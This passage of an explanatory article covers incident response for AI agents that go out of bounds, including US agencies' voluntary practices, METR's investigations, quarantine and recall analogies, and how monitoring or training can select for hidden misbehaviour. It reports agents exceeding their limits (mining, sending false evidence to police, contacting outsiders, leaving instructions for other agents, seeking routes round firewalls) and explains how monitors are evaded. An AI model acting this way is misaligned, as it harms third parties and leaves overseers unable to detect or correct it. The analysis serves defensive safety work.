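The definition doesn't require the agent to be malicious, or even to know it was breaking a rule. The word "implicit" also matters, because Anthropic had not explicitly forbidden Haiku 4.5 to submit forms but clearly did not want false evidence sent to the police. Whether that tip was "significant" is debatable.

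An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, so an action caused by an attacker's hidden instructions does not count as a control incident. ROME's mining would count if the agent started it on its own, but probably not if malicious software did the mining. Investigators may have to find the cause before they can classify the incident.

| Stage | What the practices ask for | One specific measure |
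|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls and trained staff | Allow only listed network connections, through a monitored gateway |
| Detect | Monitoring, and protection for the monitors | Place decoys that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds |
| Respond | Preserved evidence and a quick shutdown | Pause similar agents as well as the one involved |
| Recover | Proof that containment works before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
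| Report | Notice to affected parties, government and the public | Share timelines and transcripts with the victims' security staff |

Several of these measures work particularly well for agents without malice. A decoy might be a password that no task requires, so any use of it is a warning, whatever the agent intended. The agencies also want people, and models from outside the agent's family, to check the main facts. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records of an attack in which that model took part.

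The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should also have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. One reason to make some of these shutdowns automatic is that agent failures may develop faster than people can react, as participants at a NIST workshop warned in May, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

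The practices do less for outsiders. Mitiga's co-founder, whose company works in this market, points out that none of the organisations on his list of victims was training or testing an agent when it was hit. Under the practices, AI companies should notify such organisations, but the notice can come late. He writes that OpenAI told the Australian government about a breach after 84 days, and that many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. With that delay, such an organisation would have six days to save the evidence.

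The practices are voluntary, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably.

### Investigating the cause

When an agent has no malicious motive, investigators have to look for the cause in its training, its instructions and its surroundings. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. According to The Decoder, these investigations would cover what the agent did and under which conditions, how its reasoning developed, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy addresses the cause.

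The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that researchers could publish the basic facts sooner from a narrower one.

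This is much more than METR had during its six days at OpenAI. The same access could settle some of the open questions about ROME, such as whether mining raised the reward.

Researchers could run a simpler experiment by repeating AISI's exercise in a simulated network. They could correct the faulty prompt in some runs, explicitly ban contact with outsiders in others, and do both in a third group. If the ban alone stopped the behaviour, clearer instructions might be enough. If none of these changes helped, the cause would more likely lie in training.

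Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that relying only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations are the same, will try their hardest to find gaps. By motivations she means things like the Hugging Face agents' preoccupation with how a program would score them, not malice.

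### When quarantine works

Quarantine separates people who may have caught a disease from everyone else until it is clear whether they have it. It doesn't require knowing anyone's motives, so it is an attractive model for containing agents, but it prevents only harm that spreads by contact.

The message board used by the Hugging Face agents is a good candidate for cutting contacts between agents. If each agent that joined had drawn in three others on average, OpenAI would have had to cut more than two-thirds of the contacts to bring that average below one. The group would then have shrunk unless other agents kept finding the board on their own. Population pacing, which limits how many agents run at once, would also leave fewer agents to recruit.

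Isolating a machine is often not enough to cut those contacts. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a view from NIST's workshop that an agent with access to several tools and services may keep causing trouble after its host machine is isolated. People also have to revoke its passwords and access tokens. In AISI's case, an agent had left instructions on a public website for others to find, so AISI worked with the site's owner, GitHub, to remove what remained.

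Quarantining one copy of a model does not fix a fault that every copy shares. If the copies together do a million tasks a day and send a false report once in 10,000 tasks, isolating a copy that sent one still leaves about 100 false reports a day. When a car has a brake defect, the manufacturer has to recall every car of that model. The American practice of pausing similar agents resembles a recall, and it makes sense even if the agents have never communicated.

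### When suppression produces resistance

Boudry compared deleting self-reproducing AI systems to using antibiotics, which leave resistant bacteria to multiply. Douglas made a similar prediction about suppressing spiral personas. If developers use a monitor to decide which versions of an ordinary agent to keep, they could likewise end up keeping versions whose harmful behaviour the monitor doesn't detect.

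Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of a model that misbehave, 990 openly and 10 in ways that are hard to see. Each round, the monitor removes 90 percent of the open ones and 10 percent of the hidden ones.

| Round | Open | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 990 | 10 | 1 percent |
| 1 | 99 | 9 | 8 percent |
| 2 | 9.9 | 8.1 | 45 percent |
| 3 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 88 percent |

The monitor has helped a lot, because only about 8 of the 1,000 versions remain. But if the developer builds 1,000 new versions from those 8, and they resemble the ones they were built from, about 880 will misbehave in ways the monitor rarely catches.

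Training can have a similar effect on a single model. If every alarm lowers the reward, training weakens whatever sets off the alarm, which might be the misbehaviour itself or only its visible signs. To address this risk, developers following the American practices should recover from incidents during training without making later misbehaviour harder to detect.

The comparison doesn't apply when a firewall blocks an agent in ordinary use and nobody trains on the result. The next copy starts with the same weights, so it is no better at evasion than the last. An agent may look for another route during the same session, as the agents on the UN portal did, but what it learns is lost when the session ends unless it leaves notes for others. Cotra's warning is also different, because a more capable model could find gaps its predecessor missed even if nobody had ever suppressed anything.

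A developer could watch both an agent's reasoning and its network traffic, much as doctors sometimes combine drugs that work in different ways because a bacterium that resists one is unlikely to resist them all. If each monitor missed one fault in 100 and their mistakes were unrelated, only one fault in 10,000 would get past both. But their mistakes may well be related, because an agent that has learned to hide one kind of evidence may hide the other too.

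A developer can also train the model on one monitor's alarms and use a second monitor only for checking. If the first monitor stops raising alarms while the second still finds problems, the model has probably learned to avoid the alarm and kept the behaviour. This check fails if the developer discards every version the second monitor flags and builds from the rest, because that would select for versions that evade both.
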